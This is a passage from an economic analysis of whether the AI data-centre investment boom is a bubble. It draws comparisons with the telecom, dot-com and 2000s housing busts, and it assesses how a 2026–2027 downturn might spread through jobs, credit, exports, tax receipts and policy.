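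Builders justified the networks with a claim, which came from a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, checked the available data in 1998 and found that traffic was doubling about once a year. At the claimed rate, it would have grown nearly 13-fold in a year, so a company that planned for that growth would have built several times too much capacity after one year. Better equipment also let each fibre carry far more data. By 2002, when the industry was in crisis, carriers were using only 2.7 percent of the installed fibre.

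The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from mid-1999, and the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000. Its fall took two and a half years and included big rallies, as Krugman points out in *Warning*. The index rose about 35 percent in one of them, from late May to mid-July 2000. A jump like the one in November 2026 therefore gives little sign of whether a fall is over. The Nasdaq did not return to its 2000 peak until 2015.

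The telecom bust exposed weakness mainly in the companies that had taken part in the boom. Lucent had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, and Nortel about $3 billion. One of Lucent's largest borrowers was Winstar, a young company that offered businesses wireless connections. Lucent agreed to lend it up to $2 billion, and Winstar used much of the money to buy Lucent's equipment. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001. A court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it did not need so that Lucent could meet its sales targets.

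Lucent's revenue fell by more than half between its 2000 and 2002 financial years. Most of that loss came from customers who stopped ordering rather than from loans they failed to repay, so the size of the loans alone would have been a poor guide to the danger. Judging Nvidia's risk only by the size of its guarantees would underestimate it in the same way.

WorldCom's problem was fraud. It paid other telephone companies to carry its calls. These fees are a running cost, which a company must deduct from profit at once, but WorldCom recorded some of them as capital spending. If a company pays $1 billion in fees and pretends to have bought equipment that lasts ten years, it deducts only $100 million in the first year, which raises that year's reported profit by $900 million. WorldCom admitted in June 2002 to doing this with $3.8 billion, and investigators later found about $11 billion of false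 accounting of various kinds. Its bankruptcy was the largest in American history at the time.

The WorldCom case resembles the argument over how quickly hyperscalers depreciate their chips, since both concern moving costs into later years. But the hyperscalers own real chips and disclose the useful lives they assume, while WorldCom recorded past fees for using other companies' phone lines as assets.

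WorldCom is also a weaker example than it seems of a boom hiding problems. Its managers began to treat the fees as investment in early 2001, after the boom had ended, because revenue was falling short of what they had promised. The bust caused this part of the fraud, which WorldCom's internal auditors then discovered. Lucent is the better example, because its weak customers looked healthy only while they could raise money easily.

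Official data at the time also overstated the boom. In spring 2001, the government estimated that business investment had grown at an annual rate of 19.1 percent in the first quarter of 2000. The latest estimate for that quarter is 14.4 percent (Chinn 2026, *Nonresidential Fixed Investment in the DotCom Boom/Bust*). Chinn expects today's investment figures to change too. The problem is even clearer with profits. Large companies reported rising earnings to shareholders until 2000, but the revised national accounts show that corporate profits had peaked in 1997.

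The recession of 2001 was short, although unemployment kept rising until June 2003, when it reached 6.3 percent. Shareholders and bondholders bore most of the losses, and the banking system survived. Low interest rates also helped bring on another boom, in housing.

### American housing in the 2000s

Builders started more than 2 million homes in 2005, about a third more than in a typical year of the 1990s boom. Households borrowed to buy them, and their total debt doubled from about $7 trillion in 2000 to $14 trillion in 2007. Banks bundled the mortgages into bonds, and many financial companies financed those bonds with loans they had to renew every few days or weeks.

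During the US housing boom of the 2000s, many borrowers could afford their mortgages only by refinancing, which required their homes to keep gaining value. The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates from 1 to 5.25 percent by mid-2006, and house prices stopped rising. Defaults spread, and short-term lending fell sharply because lenders couldn't tell which banks held the bad mortgages. Unemployment reached 10 percent in October 2009.

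The homes were mostly sound, and people eventually lived in them. But families who had bought at peak prices lost their savings, and construction in places such as Las Vegas took many years to recover.

Besides bad loans, the housing bust exposed a long decline in work for people without degrees. This is the best-documented case of a boom hiding weakness elsewhere in the economy. *The Masking of the Decline in Manufacturing Employment by the Housing Bubble* (Charles, Hurst and Notowidigdo, 2016) starts with a puzzle about timing. American factories lost about a third of their jobs between 2000 and 2015, fairly steadily for the first decade. Yet employment among men aged 25 to 54 without a four-year degree fell mostly after 2007. If the loss of factory work was responsible, its effect should have appeared years earlier.

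Charles and colleagues argue that housing had been providing these men with other jobs. Construction employment grew by about 3 million from the mid-1990s to nearly 8 million in 2006, then fell back to its 1996 level by 2010. From 1980 to 2007, roughly 30 percent of men of that age without degrees worked in either manufacturing or construction. As factories cut jobs after 2000, construction jobs made up almost exactly for the loss. By 2014 the combined share had fallen to 23 percent, and the men's employment rate had fallen to 79 percent, from about 85 percent in 2000.

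National totals can't prove this, because something else might have moved both industries. So the three economists compared metropolitan areas, a design they set out in Charles, Hurst and Notowidigdo (2013), in *Housing Booms, Manufacturing Decline, and Labor Market Outcomes*. In simplified form, they estimated:

Change in employment = a + b × manufacturing decline + c × housing boom + other local differences

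Some areas lost many factories but had no housing boom, some had a boom without the losses, and others had both or neither. Areas with only the losses show the effect of factory closures alone, and areas with both show how much of that effect a boom can offset.

A city that is hiring attracts buyers, which pushes up house prices, so a link between jobs and house prices doesn't show that housing created the work. The researchers therefore looked for cities where house prices had suddenly begun to rise faster, which is more likely to reflect speculation than a gradual improvement in local jobs. They predicted each area's manufacturing losses from the industries it had in 2000 and how those industries fared nationally, so that a problem peculiar to one city would not distort the result.

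Charles and colleagues found that the decline in manufacturing significantly reduced employment between 2000 and 2006, while housing booms raised it by about the same amount. They calculate that factory losses explained roughly 40 percent of the fall in employment over the whole decade, and that these losses would have appeared in national data sooner without the housing boom. Their evidence from following individual workers who had lost factory jobs supported the same conclusion.

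The boom often helped different people from the ones the closures hurt. Older men without degrees lost factory work, while much of the new work went to younger people and immigrants. This was hard to see in averages, which combined growing cities with shrinking ones and, within each city, people who gained with people who lost.

The 2016 article's claim that total jobs in manufacturing and construction were essentially constant from 2000 to 2006 looks weaker than the rest of its argument. In current payroll data, factories lost about 3 million jobs in those years and construction gained only about 1 million, so construction alone didn't fill the gap across the whole workforce. The housing boom also created jobs in property sales, mortgage lending and local shops, which the comparison of cities includes but the total for manufacturing and construction does not.

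The study weakens one defence of the current economy, because a low unemployment rate can't rule out a slow decline in one kind of work that a temporary boom is hiding. Unemployment of 4.0 percent is good evidence against a hidden recession, but the rate was nearly as low in 2007, when a third of a generation's factory jobs were disappearing.

The AI boom is much less able to do this because it employs few people. In Furman's simulation, the data centres and the rise in AI shares together lower unemployment by 0.3 percentage points, or about half a million people. The housing boom supported several times as many in a smaller workforce. If the AI boom is masking anything on the scale of the 2000s, it is more likely to be in consumer spending or tax receipts than in employment.

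### Why debt makes a bust worse

The difference between 2001 and 2008 fits a longer pattern. In *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor studied share and house prices in 17 countries since 1870. They counted a bubble when inflation-adjusted prices rose unusually far above trend and then fell by more than 15 percent within three years. They then compared how GDP per person changed in the recessions that followed bubbles that coincided with fast growth in bank lending and those that did not.

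Share-price bubbles did little lasting damage on their own, but those accompanied by a lending boom led to deeper recessions and slower recoveries. Housing bubbles with fast lending growth did the most damage. Five years after the resulting recession began, a typical economy was still several percent poorer than it would have been after an ordinary one. Lending booms also made a banking crisis more likely.

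Debt spreads and prolongs the damage when a bubble bursts. A borrower whose investment loses half its value still has to repay the full loan and may cut other spending for years, whereas a shareholder with the same loss owes nothing. Banks that lose money lend less, including to customers who had nothing to do with the bubble. Borrowers who have to sell assets push prices down further, which gets other borrowers into trouble.

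On this evidence, if AI spending is a bubble, it should be one of the less dangerous kinds. Wang and Chen note that it has not involved widespread household borrowing, as a housing boom does. Hepp counted about $1 trillion of AI debt, which is about 3 percent of GDP, and leases that have yet to start would add another 4 percent. American households added $7 trillion of debt between 2000 and 2007, about half of 2007 GDP.

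The comparison is less comforting for two reasons. Jordà, Schularick and Taylor measured bank lending, so their method would miss much of the AI industry's debt, which is in bonds, leases and private credit. The boom also relies more on borrowing than it used to, so an AI bust in 2029 might belong to a different category from one in 2026.

### Do bubbles leave something useful behind?

Some economists think the waste is worth it. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), Carlota Perez argues that each great technology since the 1770s has gone through two phases of 20 to 30 years each. In the first, installation, investors pour money into the new technology and build far too much, and the market eventually crashes. In the second, deployment, the rest of the economy learns to use what they built, and most people benefit.

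In *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012), the economist and venture capitalist Bill Janeway argues that nobody can calculate the return on a truly new kind of network, so careful investors won't pay for it but speculators sometimes will. He judges a bubble by what people are speculating on and whether the money comes from capital markets or banks. The housing boom does badly on both tests, whereas the internet boom does well because it built new infrastructure and mostly hurt shareholders.

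Fibre is the strongest modern example. Cable buried in 2000 was still good in 2010, and a new owner could increase its capacity by changing the equipment at each end. Global Crossing had spent many billions of dollars on its network, and in 2003 a Singaporean company bought most of the reorganised business for $250 million. Owners who had paid so little could charge low prices and still make money. Video streaming and cloud computing used this cheap capacity as they grew.

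AI data centres would leave behind less of value than railways or fibre cables, because most of the money goes on chips that their owners expect to last only about six years. The table shows how much of a 1 GW campus's original cost would be left if demand fell short of expectations for four years and then recovered, assuming that each part loses value evenly over its life. It includes a fibre cable or railway that lasts 40 years for comparison.

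| Asset | Life (years) | Original cost ($ billion) | Left after four years ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and other computing equipment | 6 | 27.3 | 9.1 |
| Buildings and power equipment | 20 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Whole campus | – | 41.0 | 20.1 |
| Fibre or track of the same cost | 40 | 41.0 | 36.9 |

The campus keeps about half its value and the fibre keeps 90 percent. Even this overstates the value of the chips, since newer chips would probably do the same work with less electricity by then. The wait may also be longer than four years. Wang and Chen cite Paul David's work on electric motors, which found that factories took decades to become much more productive because owners first had to reorganise how they worked. If companies adapt to AI that slowly, they will be using chips bought years from now.

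Cheap chips can still do some good before they wear out. A researcher or start-up that could not afford a thousand chips in 2026 might rent them for very little in a glut, and the results could last much longer than the hardware. Trained models don't wear out, though they do go out of date. Princeton CITP suggests that open-weight models could be the lasting asset, because anyone can keep using and improving them after the company that paid for the training has failed. That seems plausible for existing models, but it is a weak reason to spend $10 trillion, since a downloadable model costs a tiny fraction of that.

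The useful infrastructure a bubble leaves behind should also be compared with what the same money and workers would otherwise have produced, or with building the same network more slowly, rather than with nothing. The United States built its interstate motorways over several decades, mostly with fuel taxes and without a speculative boom.

### Where AI differs from each case

Wang and Chen call comparisons with earlier technology booms "useful but dangerous". AI looks better than each of the four cases in some respects and worse in others.

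| Compared with | Why AI may be safer | Why AI may be riskier |
|---|---|---|
| British railways | The largest builders have big profits from other businesses | Railway companies could use their track for generations |
| American railways | Customers already fill the data centres, while many railways ran far ahead of settlement | Many railways had no local competitor, but an AI customer can switch suppliers quickly |
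| Telecoms and internet | Computing is scarce, while carriers left nearly all their fibre unused | Nvidia's commitments to support customers equal roughly half a year's sales, against about a quarter of a year's at Lucent |
| US housing | Households have not borrowed to take part | People always need somewhere to live, but nobody has to rent an old chip |

Fibre carriers were also short of capacity on some routes in 1998, but they had far too much by 2001 because the networks they had started building during the shortage all opened at about the same time.

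Choosing only these four cases is misleading because they are famous for having ended badly. People don't usually cite the cloud computing of the 2010s as a warning, although some investors complained for years about how much Amazon was spending on it. *Leveraged Bubbles* has a milder form of the same problem. Its definition of a bubble requires prices to fall, so its results can show how bad a bust is likely to be but not how likely a boom is to end in one.

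People who argue that investment booms leave useful infrastructure behind also choose their examples by outcome. They cite railways and fibre, which later generations needed, but not the technologies that investors paid for and nobody wanted.

Few studies choose booms without regard to how they ended. One is Greenwood and colleagues' study of industries whose shares had soared, about half of which crashed. Van Nieuwerburgh's list of five large American building booms is another rough check, since he seems to have chosen them for their size. Canals helped push eight states into default in the early 1840s, railways and telecommunications had the busts described above, and several of the holding companies that owned electric utilities collapsed after 1929. Only the motorways, which the government paid for, avoided this kind of trouble. Four out of five is a worse record than in Greenwood's study,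 but five cases are too few to estimate the odds for another boom.

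## How a downturn would spread

Suppose AI companies decide in 2027 that they have built enough, and cut their yearly spending on American data centres by $200 billion, about a quarter of the current total. If 75 percent of that money would have gone on imports, as Furman assumes, American producers lose $50 billion of sales and foreign producers lose $150 billion. The American loss is only about 0.15 percent of GDP. A severe US downturn would need something else to go wrong, such as a lasting collapse in share prices or a shortage of credit.

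### Cancelled orders and construction jobs

Chip orders would probably fall first. A company can stop buying chips within a quarter or two, but it will usually finish a half-built data centre if a tenant has signed the lease. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, expects hyperscalers to stop construction, especially at sites they don't own. Suppliers can get stuck with parts they have already bought. Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory in 2001 after its customers stopped ordering.

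In Furman's simulation, a $200 billion cut would put about 100,000 Americans out of work, too few to change the national unemployment rate much. The effect would be far more visible near the sites. Oracle promised 4,000 construction jobs at Project Jupiter alone, and most workers on a project like that would have to leave the area to find similar work.

Order backlogs would soften the blow for makers of transformers and gas turbines, which have other customers waiting. Skilled workers who lost data-centre jobs could move to other employers, who have been short of them. But builders will hire them only if they have projects of their own, and with mortgage rates above 7 percent many don't.

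### Household spending

Share prices can fall in days, but households take a year or two to adjust their spending. On the estimates given earlier, a lasting $10 trillion loss would cut household spending by roughly $200 billion to $320 billion a year, several times the direct loss from cancelled data centres. The effect would fade if prices recovered, as they partly did in late November.

American households are more exposed to a fall in share prices than they were in the dot-com crash. The forecasting firm Oxford Economics put their direct and indirect shareholdings at about 250 percent of their yearly disposable income, up from 180 percent in 2000 (Pringle, 2025, *America is 'flirting with recession' if tech investment slows*).

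Borrowing can speed up a fall in prices. Randall (2026), in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, lists ordinary investors' growing use of borrowed money among regulators' concerns. An investor might buy $100,000 of shares with $50,000 of savings and a $50,000 loan from a broker. American rules require the broker to demand more money, or sell the shares, once the investor's stake drops below 25 percent of the shares' value. That happens when the shares have fallen by a third, to about $66,700. Nvidia fell by more than 40 percent between its October peak and November 20, so anyone who had bought only Nvidia shares this way at the peak had to add cash or sell while prices were falling.

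### Defaults by neoclouds and project companies

A neocloud can keep paying its lenders for some time after demand weakens, because its customers are bound by contracts. It becomes vulnerable when a large contract ends or a loan falls due. In *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?*, Krugman (2026) writes that companies such as CoreWeave "may very well go bust".

When a neocloud fails, another company can buy its chips and keep renting them out. On the earlier break-even figures, the owner of a new campus needs $2.39 per GPU-hour to cover its capital costs. A buyer who got a nearly new campus out of bankruptcy at 30 percent of its original cost would need about 72 cents, plus 16 cents for electricity. That buyer could undercut competitors who had paid full price, and some of them might then default. This could take a year or more, because existing contracts delay the fall in rents.

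Guarantees from Meta, Nvidia and Broadcom would protect many lenders by moving their losses to richer companies. Lenders can also extend a loan rather than seize chips they can't sell. A hyperscaler might buy a failed campus for its grid connection, though probably not while cancelling its own projects.

### Losses at lenders, insurers and pension funds

Hepp estimates that a severe downturn would cause permanent losses of $60 billion to $140 billion on AI debt, which is small relative to the American financial system. Banks have roughly $2.5 trillion of equity capital and earn close to $300 billion a year, so they could survive even if they bore the whole loss. The losses would be more serious if a few lenders held most of the bad loans.

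Savers would feel losses on shares much sooner than losses on loans. Baker expects big losses for people with index funds in their retirement accounts, for pension funds, and perhaps for people who hold annuities (insurance contracts that pay a retirement income). A pension fund that promises fixed benefits can recover its losses over many years, but the employer or taxpayers may have to put in more money.

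Losses on private loans would appear slowly, because private credit funds estimate the value of their own loans. Many funds open to ordinary investors cap total withdrawals at about 5 percent of the fund each quarter. The cap prevents a run on the fund, but leaves people unable to get their money out when they are most worried. State guarantee schemes give annuity holders some protection, typically up to $250,000.

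Philip Jefferson, the vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, warned in November 2025 that heavy borrowing could deepen losses if AI disappointed investors, according to Treasury Today. Companies have borrowed far more since then.

### Credit for everyone else

How much those losses would reduce lending depends on who takes them. A bank with $100 of assets and $10 of capital that loses $1 is left with $99 of assets and $9 of capital. To get back to a capital ratio of 10 percent without raising money, it must cut lending by $9. A private credit fund with $50 of capital behind $100 of assets has to cut lending by only $1 to restore its ratio after the same loss. So $50 billion of losses could reduce lending by up to $450 billion if banks took them all, but by about $50 billion if private credit funds did. This is why the disagreement between Hepp and Van Nieuwerburgh over the banks' share of AI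 debt matters.

Banks don't have to shrink this much in practice. Most hold more capital than regulators require, and $50 billion is about two months of the industry's profit. A rise in interest rates could do more damage. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* explains that higher rates lower the value of the fixed-rate loans and bonds that lenders already own, which can leave them less able to lend.

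Bond investors can raise borrowing costs within days, while banks usually take several months to tighten their lending standards. But an AI bust would also remove some very large borrowers from the market. If Alphabet and Meta stopped selling record amounts of bonds, a financially sound manufacturer might borrow more cheaply, even as riskier companies lost access to credit.

### Exporters

Countries that make AI equipment would suffer mainly from the direct loss of orders. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*), so exporters couldn't easily find other buyers.

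If a third of the $150 billion of lost foreign sales came from Taiwan, the loss would be $50 billion, or about 5 percent of Taiwan's roughly $1 trillion GDP. GDP would fall by less than that, because Taiwanese factories import many of the parts they assemble, but the effect would still be far larger than in the United States.

South Korea's exports were more than 80 percent higher in September than a year earlier, and Japan's were up by a fifth, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. The article also says that Asia's export boom is hiding weak consumer spending. AI may therefore mask weakness more in some Asian economies than in the United States, which imports the equipment they sell.

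Share prices would respond immediately, and trade within a few months. Taiwan's main share index fell 3,737.67 points in one day, its largest ever one-day points fall, amid doubts about US data-centre policy after the midterms, according to The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026). The fall was a record in points partly because the index had climbed so high.

Phone and laptop makers could offset some of the loss by buying memory chips that AI companies no longer wanted. But they would probably pay much less, so export earnings would fall even if factories stayed busy.

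### Tax receipts

Investors pay most of their capital gains tax in the year after they sell, so a market fall affects the federal budget after a delay. After the dot-com crash, tax on capital gains fell from about $127 billion for 2000 to $49 billion for 2002.

Corporate tax receipts could briefly rise. Companies can deduct the whole cost of new equipment at once, so if two-thirds of the $200 billion spending cut were equipment, profitable companies would have about $133 billion less to deduct. At the federal rate of 21 percent, they would owe $28 billion more in the first year. That increase would disappear if their profits also fell.

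State and local governments have less room to borrow than the federal government. Most states must balance their budgets, so in a downturn they would have to draw on reserves, raise taxes or cut spending. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, gets more than a third of its revenue from them. Much of that comes from a yearly tax on computer equipment, and the equipment's taxable value drops quickly unless companies keep replacing it.

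### The published scenarios

In October 2025, Oxford Economics modelled two versions of a technology downturn. One was mainly American, and the other added falls in foreign share prices similar to those of 2002.

In the same month Gita Gopinath, who had just left her post as the IMF's second-in-command, estimated that a repeat of the dot-com crash would wipe out $35 trillion of wealth. American households would lose more than $20 trillion, the part Ramzanali cites, and foreign investors would lose some $15 trillion.

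The newest official scenario is in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in October. In it, investors lose faith in AI profits, American investment drops, Asian exports suffer, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens. World GDP is 1.1 percent lower by 2028 and US output 1.8 percent lower, according to 中财网's *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影* (2026). The IMF told reporters that the scenario was not a forecast, and didn't say how likely it was.

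The table compares these with the estimates by Bivens and Furman discussed earlier.

| Scenario | Shock assumed | Channels included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Economics, 2025: US downturn | Technology investment slows and US share prices fall | Investment, household wealth, modest effects abroad | US growth of 0.8% in 2026; world growth of 2.0% instead of 2.5% |
| Oxford Economics, 2025: global downturn | The same, plus several quarters of falling share prices abroad | The same, with larger effects abroad | World growth of 1.7% in 2026 |
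| Gopinath, 2025 | Share prices fall as in the dot-com crash, destroying $35 trillion | Consumer spending only | US growth 2 points lower |
| Bivens | Households lose $10 trillion and AI's extra investment stops | Consumer spending, investment before imports | US growth about 1 point lower |
| Furman, 2026 | The buildout ends and AI share gains disappear | Investment, imports, household wealth, interest rates | US growth 0.5 points lower in the first year, 0.25 in the second |
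| IMF, 2026 | AI profits disappoint; investment and share prices fall | Investment, household wealth, trade, the dollar | World GDP 1.1% lower by 2028; US GDP 1.8% lower |

The size of the assumed market fall explains much of the gap between the American estimates. Gopinath assumes that households lose twice as much as Bivens does, and that they cut spending by about 3.5 cents for each dollar lost, while Bivens uses 2 cents. These two differences account for nearly all of the gap between her estimate of 2 points and the 0.65 points that Bivens attributes to shares. Furman's estimate is smaller still, partly because he subtracts imports.

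None of those three calculations includes a wave of defaults or the damage to American exporters from weaker economies abroad. The IMF's scenario does include the damage to exporters, which may help explain why its figure for the United States is more than twice Furman's two-year total of 0.75 percent.

Most of the 1.1 percent world loss that the IMF estimates falls outside the United States. The IMF usually weights countries by what their incomes can buy locally, which gives the United States about 15 percent of the world economy. With that weighting, a 1.8 percent American loss accounts for only about 0.3 points of the world loss, so other countries must lose about 1 percent of their output on average. Oxford's lower baseline suggests that it weights countries at market exchange rates, which give the United States about a quarter of the world economy, so its world figures aren't directly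 comparable. In Oxford's global scenario, output in Mexico, Canada, Vietnam, Taiwan, South Korea and Malaysia is at least 1.5 percent lower by 2027.

News reports differ on the size of the loss in the IMF's scenario. 凤凰网 gives a loss of up to 1.3 percentage points from world growth in 2028 alone, which would normally leave GDP at least 1.3 percent lower, not the 1.1 percent reported elsewhere. Both figures could be right if the world economy were slightly above its baseline before the bust. Kurtenbach notes that the IMF's baseline already assumes AI demand will moderate, so the scenario compares a bust with a slowdown in that demand, not with a continuing boom.

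The autumn's fall in technology shares was a partial test of how a downturn would spread. *After the Bubble Bursts* (Krugman, 2026) reports that Oxford thought a 25 percent fall in these shares was a reasonable benchmark, and that an index of hyperscalers was down 27 percent from its peak by November 8. US unemployment still fell that month. But companies had not cut their investment, share prices soon recovered some of the loss, and households had little time to react.

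Central banks and regulators have also published warnings, which are harder to compare. The Bank of England warned in October 2025 that a sharp market correction had become more likely, but did not estimate how much economic output would be lost in one. The European Central Bank and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, raised similar concerns late that year. Randall reports that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the world's financial regulators, and Canada's banking regulator also raised such concerns in August 2026.

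The Federal Reserve tests large banks every year against a downturn much worse than most of these scenarios, with unemployment of about 10 percent and share prices falling by half or more. The results provide little information about lenders that aren't banks.

### What the Federal Reserve could do

The Fed normally cuts interest rates in a recession, but investors think it is almost certain to raise them at its next meeting, on December 8–9. Under the interest-rate rule described earlier, inflation of 3.8 percent instead of 2 percent raises the target rate by 2.7 points. If inflation stayed at 3.8 percent, output would have to fall by 2.7 percent, a serious recession, to offset that increase.

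Inflation would probably fall, because a bust would lower chip prices, free electricians for other work and reduce household spending. The Fed also has more room to cut interest rates than it had in the 2010s, when its rate was close to zero for years. The main risk is that it would cut too late, because it might wait several months until it saw inflation falling.

Even quick rate cuts might not save AI companies. In his warning about the dot-com crash, Krugman notes that repeated cuts in 2001 did not stop technology shares from falling, and argues that interest rates matter little for assets that wear out fast. The arithmetic supports him on chips. If investors' required return drops from 10 to 8 percent, the value of five years of steady income from a chip rises by about 5 percent, compared with 15 percent for 20 years of income from a building. His argument is weaker for the shares of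 companies such as Microsoft, because most of their value comes from profits expected long after today's chips have worn out.

The Fed can also make emergency loans, which would help more if the trouble were a panic among lenders. Since 2010 the law has allowed these loans only through programmes open to many borrowers, so the Fed couldn't use them to rescue one failing neocloud.

### What the government could afford

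In *Too Many Thoughts on AI-Driven Spending and the U.S. Macroeconomy*, Bivens thinks the Fed and Congress should respond to a slump by replacing the lost spending, whatever the cause. Replacing 1 percent of GDP would cost roughly $340 billion a year. Some government spending rises automatically when people lose their jobs, but Bivens says recent legislation has weakened this protection by cutting Medicaid health insurance and food aid.

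The US government already owes about $39 trillion, so each extra percentage point of interest would eventually cost it $390 billion a year, although about a fifth of that would go to other parts of the government. Ruchir Sharma, the chairman of Rockefeller International, noted in *Foreign Affairs* in October that the government is also running a deficit of more than 6 percent of GDP. He thinks rising bond yields are likely to burst the bubble.

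He also argues that deficits have supported more than half of corporate profits. This rests on an accounting identity:

Profits = investment + government deficit + trade balance + dividends − household saving

If one sector spends more than it earns, the rest of the economy must run a matching surplus. If AI investment collapsed, profits would fall by the same amount unless something else, such as a larger government deficit, made up the difference. But imports would fall too, which would improve the trade balance and protect most of those profits. Sharma's "more than half" has the same weakness as claims about AI's share of growth. Some items in the sum are negative, so the positive ones can add up to more than the total.

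The government's options would depend heavily on what sets off the downturn. If AI profits disappoint, frightened investors will probably buy government bonds, which lowers yields and makes stimulus cheaper. That happened on a small scale in the autumn, when the ten-year yield fell as shares dropped. If investors instead lose confidence in government debt, yields will rise while shares fall, and extra borrowing could make things worse. Ten-year yields are still near 5 percent, so nobody can rule that out.

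Other governments have similar limits. The IMF has warned that many countries have too much debt to shield consumers from another jump in oil prices (金融界, *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险*, 2026). Oil was already above $100 a barrel in October (Lawder, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, 2026). An AI bust would add to the pressure on countries that had spent heavily in response to the energy shock.

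### Whether to rescue AI companies

AI companies raised the idea of government support well before the market fell. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of a government "backstop" for its borrowing, then withdrew the remark. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, saying other labs would replace any that failed.

Supporters of a rescue can argue that the United States would fall behind China if its labs stopped training new models. Hospitals, banks and the armed forces may also come to depend on services that a bankrupt company could switch off. If several companies failed at once, their lenders might stop lending to sound businesses.

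Most of these aims don't require saving shareholders. A bankrupt company can keep running while a court finds it a new owner, and most of the chips would still work. Promising a rescue would also encourage companies to take on the kind of debt that makes a rescue necessary. The national security argument is stronger for research, which a new owner might cut because it brings in no money for years.

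Ramzanali opposes bailouts for AI firms, technology companies and their financiers. He wants Congress to extend unemployment insurance to give ordinary people more time, turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud, and keep paying for AI research. If the government does help a company, he thinks the public should get something in return, such as shares.

The government's 10 percent stake in Intel shows how hard such a bargain is to judge. Baker notes that the shares were worth considerably more in November than the government had paid, even after falling 39 percent in 2026. But he says Trump also steered contracts to Intel, and if the government overpaid for those, the public may have lost money overall.

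A public cloud would also be difficult in practice because the government would be buying chips with a few useful years left. It would need users ready to start at once and a budget to replace the hardware later.

### How much damage economists expect

In late October, Krugman predicted that nervous lenders and denials of building permits would slow the boom and perhaps let the bubble "deflate rather than bursting". That would limit the total loss, because companies would abandon some of the worst projects before spending money on them.

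By November 8 Krugman sounded much gloomier, writing that a burst bubble would "almost surely cause a recession", probably a worse one than in 2001, with unemployment high for years. This is compatible with his earlier view because it applies only if the boom ends suddenly. But the calculations above do not by themselves predict a recession. Econbrowser describes a rough consensus that lower consumer spending alone would not make GDP shrink. For Krugman to be right, there would probably also have to be a panic, a credit squeeze or a poor policy response.

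Baker wants the bubble to burst as soon as possible. He compares it to central planners pouring money into obsolete factories, and says each year of delay makes the eventual pain worse. The growth in borrowing supports his argument, since a bust in 2029 would leave more debt than one now. But today's data centres are full of paying customers, so a sudden stop would cancel some worthwhile projects. A slowdown that hit the weakest borrowers first would waste less than a sudden stop.

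Ramzanali fears something closer to the 2008 financial crisis. AI companies own parts of one another, so trouble at one could spread quickly, and outsiders can't see who has lent to whom. That is a good reason to investigate the debt now. His case for an economy-wide crash is weaker where he relies on the claim that AI supplied over 90 percent of economic growth in early 2025, because that figure doesn't subtract imports.

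Bivens expects an ordinary slump that the usual remedies could treat. He puts America's sustainable growth at under 2 percent a year, so losing 1 percentage point of growth would be "halfway to recession" and unemployment would start to rise. He saw no danger of a financial crisis yet, partly because companies were paying for most investment out of profits. That is less reassuring now that the hyperscalers' capital spending is outpacing their cash flow.

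Finance professors also disagree. In October, Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* asked a panel whether the amount of money invested in AI puts the economy at risk, and whether the way money flows within the industry adds to that risk. The table gives the answers of the six panel members whose reasons the article printed.

| Question | Expert | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
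| Is the economy at risk? | John Cochrane, Stanford | Disagree | Wars and financial crises, which hit many industries, are more dangerous |
| | Steve Kaplan, Chicago Booth | Agree | The risk is probably real, but the expected benefits are very high |
| | Loretta Mester, Pennsylvania | Agree | Hyperscalers dominate share indexes and have borrowed more |
| Do the industry's money flows add to the risk? | Darrell Duffie, Stanford | Agree | Links between suppliers and users of funding make the industry more fragile |
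| | Campbell Harvey, Duke | Uncertain | Nvidia's lending is small compared with its cash flow |
| | Jonathan Parker, MIT | Disagree | Lending by chip suppliers keeps risk away from banks and pension funds |

Parker's point holds when Nvidia invests its own cash. It is less convincing for guarantees, which bring in outside lenders who would take the loss if Nvidia couldn't pay.

Many more people who work in finance now see AI as a risk to financial stability. In the Federal Reserve's autumn survey of market contacts, 87 percent named it, up from 50 percent in the spring, according to International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026). These figures measure how many people mention the risk, not how likely or harmful they think it is.

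The *Wall Street Journal* surveyed opinion after the November sell-off and found agreement that a bust would be painful but a "live debate" about how painful, according to the extract in Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026). Many of the people it describes think a large fall in AI investment could cripple growth, even if the AI market deflates without crashing. For the United States, this view is hard to reconcile with how much of the equipment is imported.

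### What a bust would reveal and what it would cause

A neocloud that fails in a downturn may never have had a viable business, or the downturn may have ruined a viable one. One way to tell is whether customer revenue covered its debt payments at the rents it charged before the crash. The business was weak all along if it already needed Nvidia's cash to pay its interest, but it was viable if it covered its payments until a bankrupt rival's chips came back on the market at a third of the price.

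The same distinction applies elsewhere in the economy.

| | Already there, and likely to come to light | New damage |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Sales that depended on suppliers' or investors' money | Sound companies failing because rents collapse |
| Lenders | Loans that were never likely to be repaid in full | Less credit for businesses outside AI |
| American households | Consumption that relied on rich shareholders, and slow growth in pay | Lost jobs in construction, shops and restaurants |
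| Asian exporters | Weak consumer spending at home | Idle factories and lost export income |
| Public finances | Budgets that relied on capital gains | Higher spending on the unemployed, and cuts by states |

A downturn would ease some existing problems. Housebuilders might find workers and benefit from cheaper mortgages, and other manufacturers might get memory chips at normal prices. But the weak trend in pay would probably get worse, because employers who were barely hiring before the bust would have even less reason to hire.

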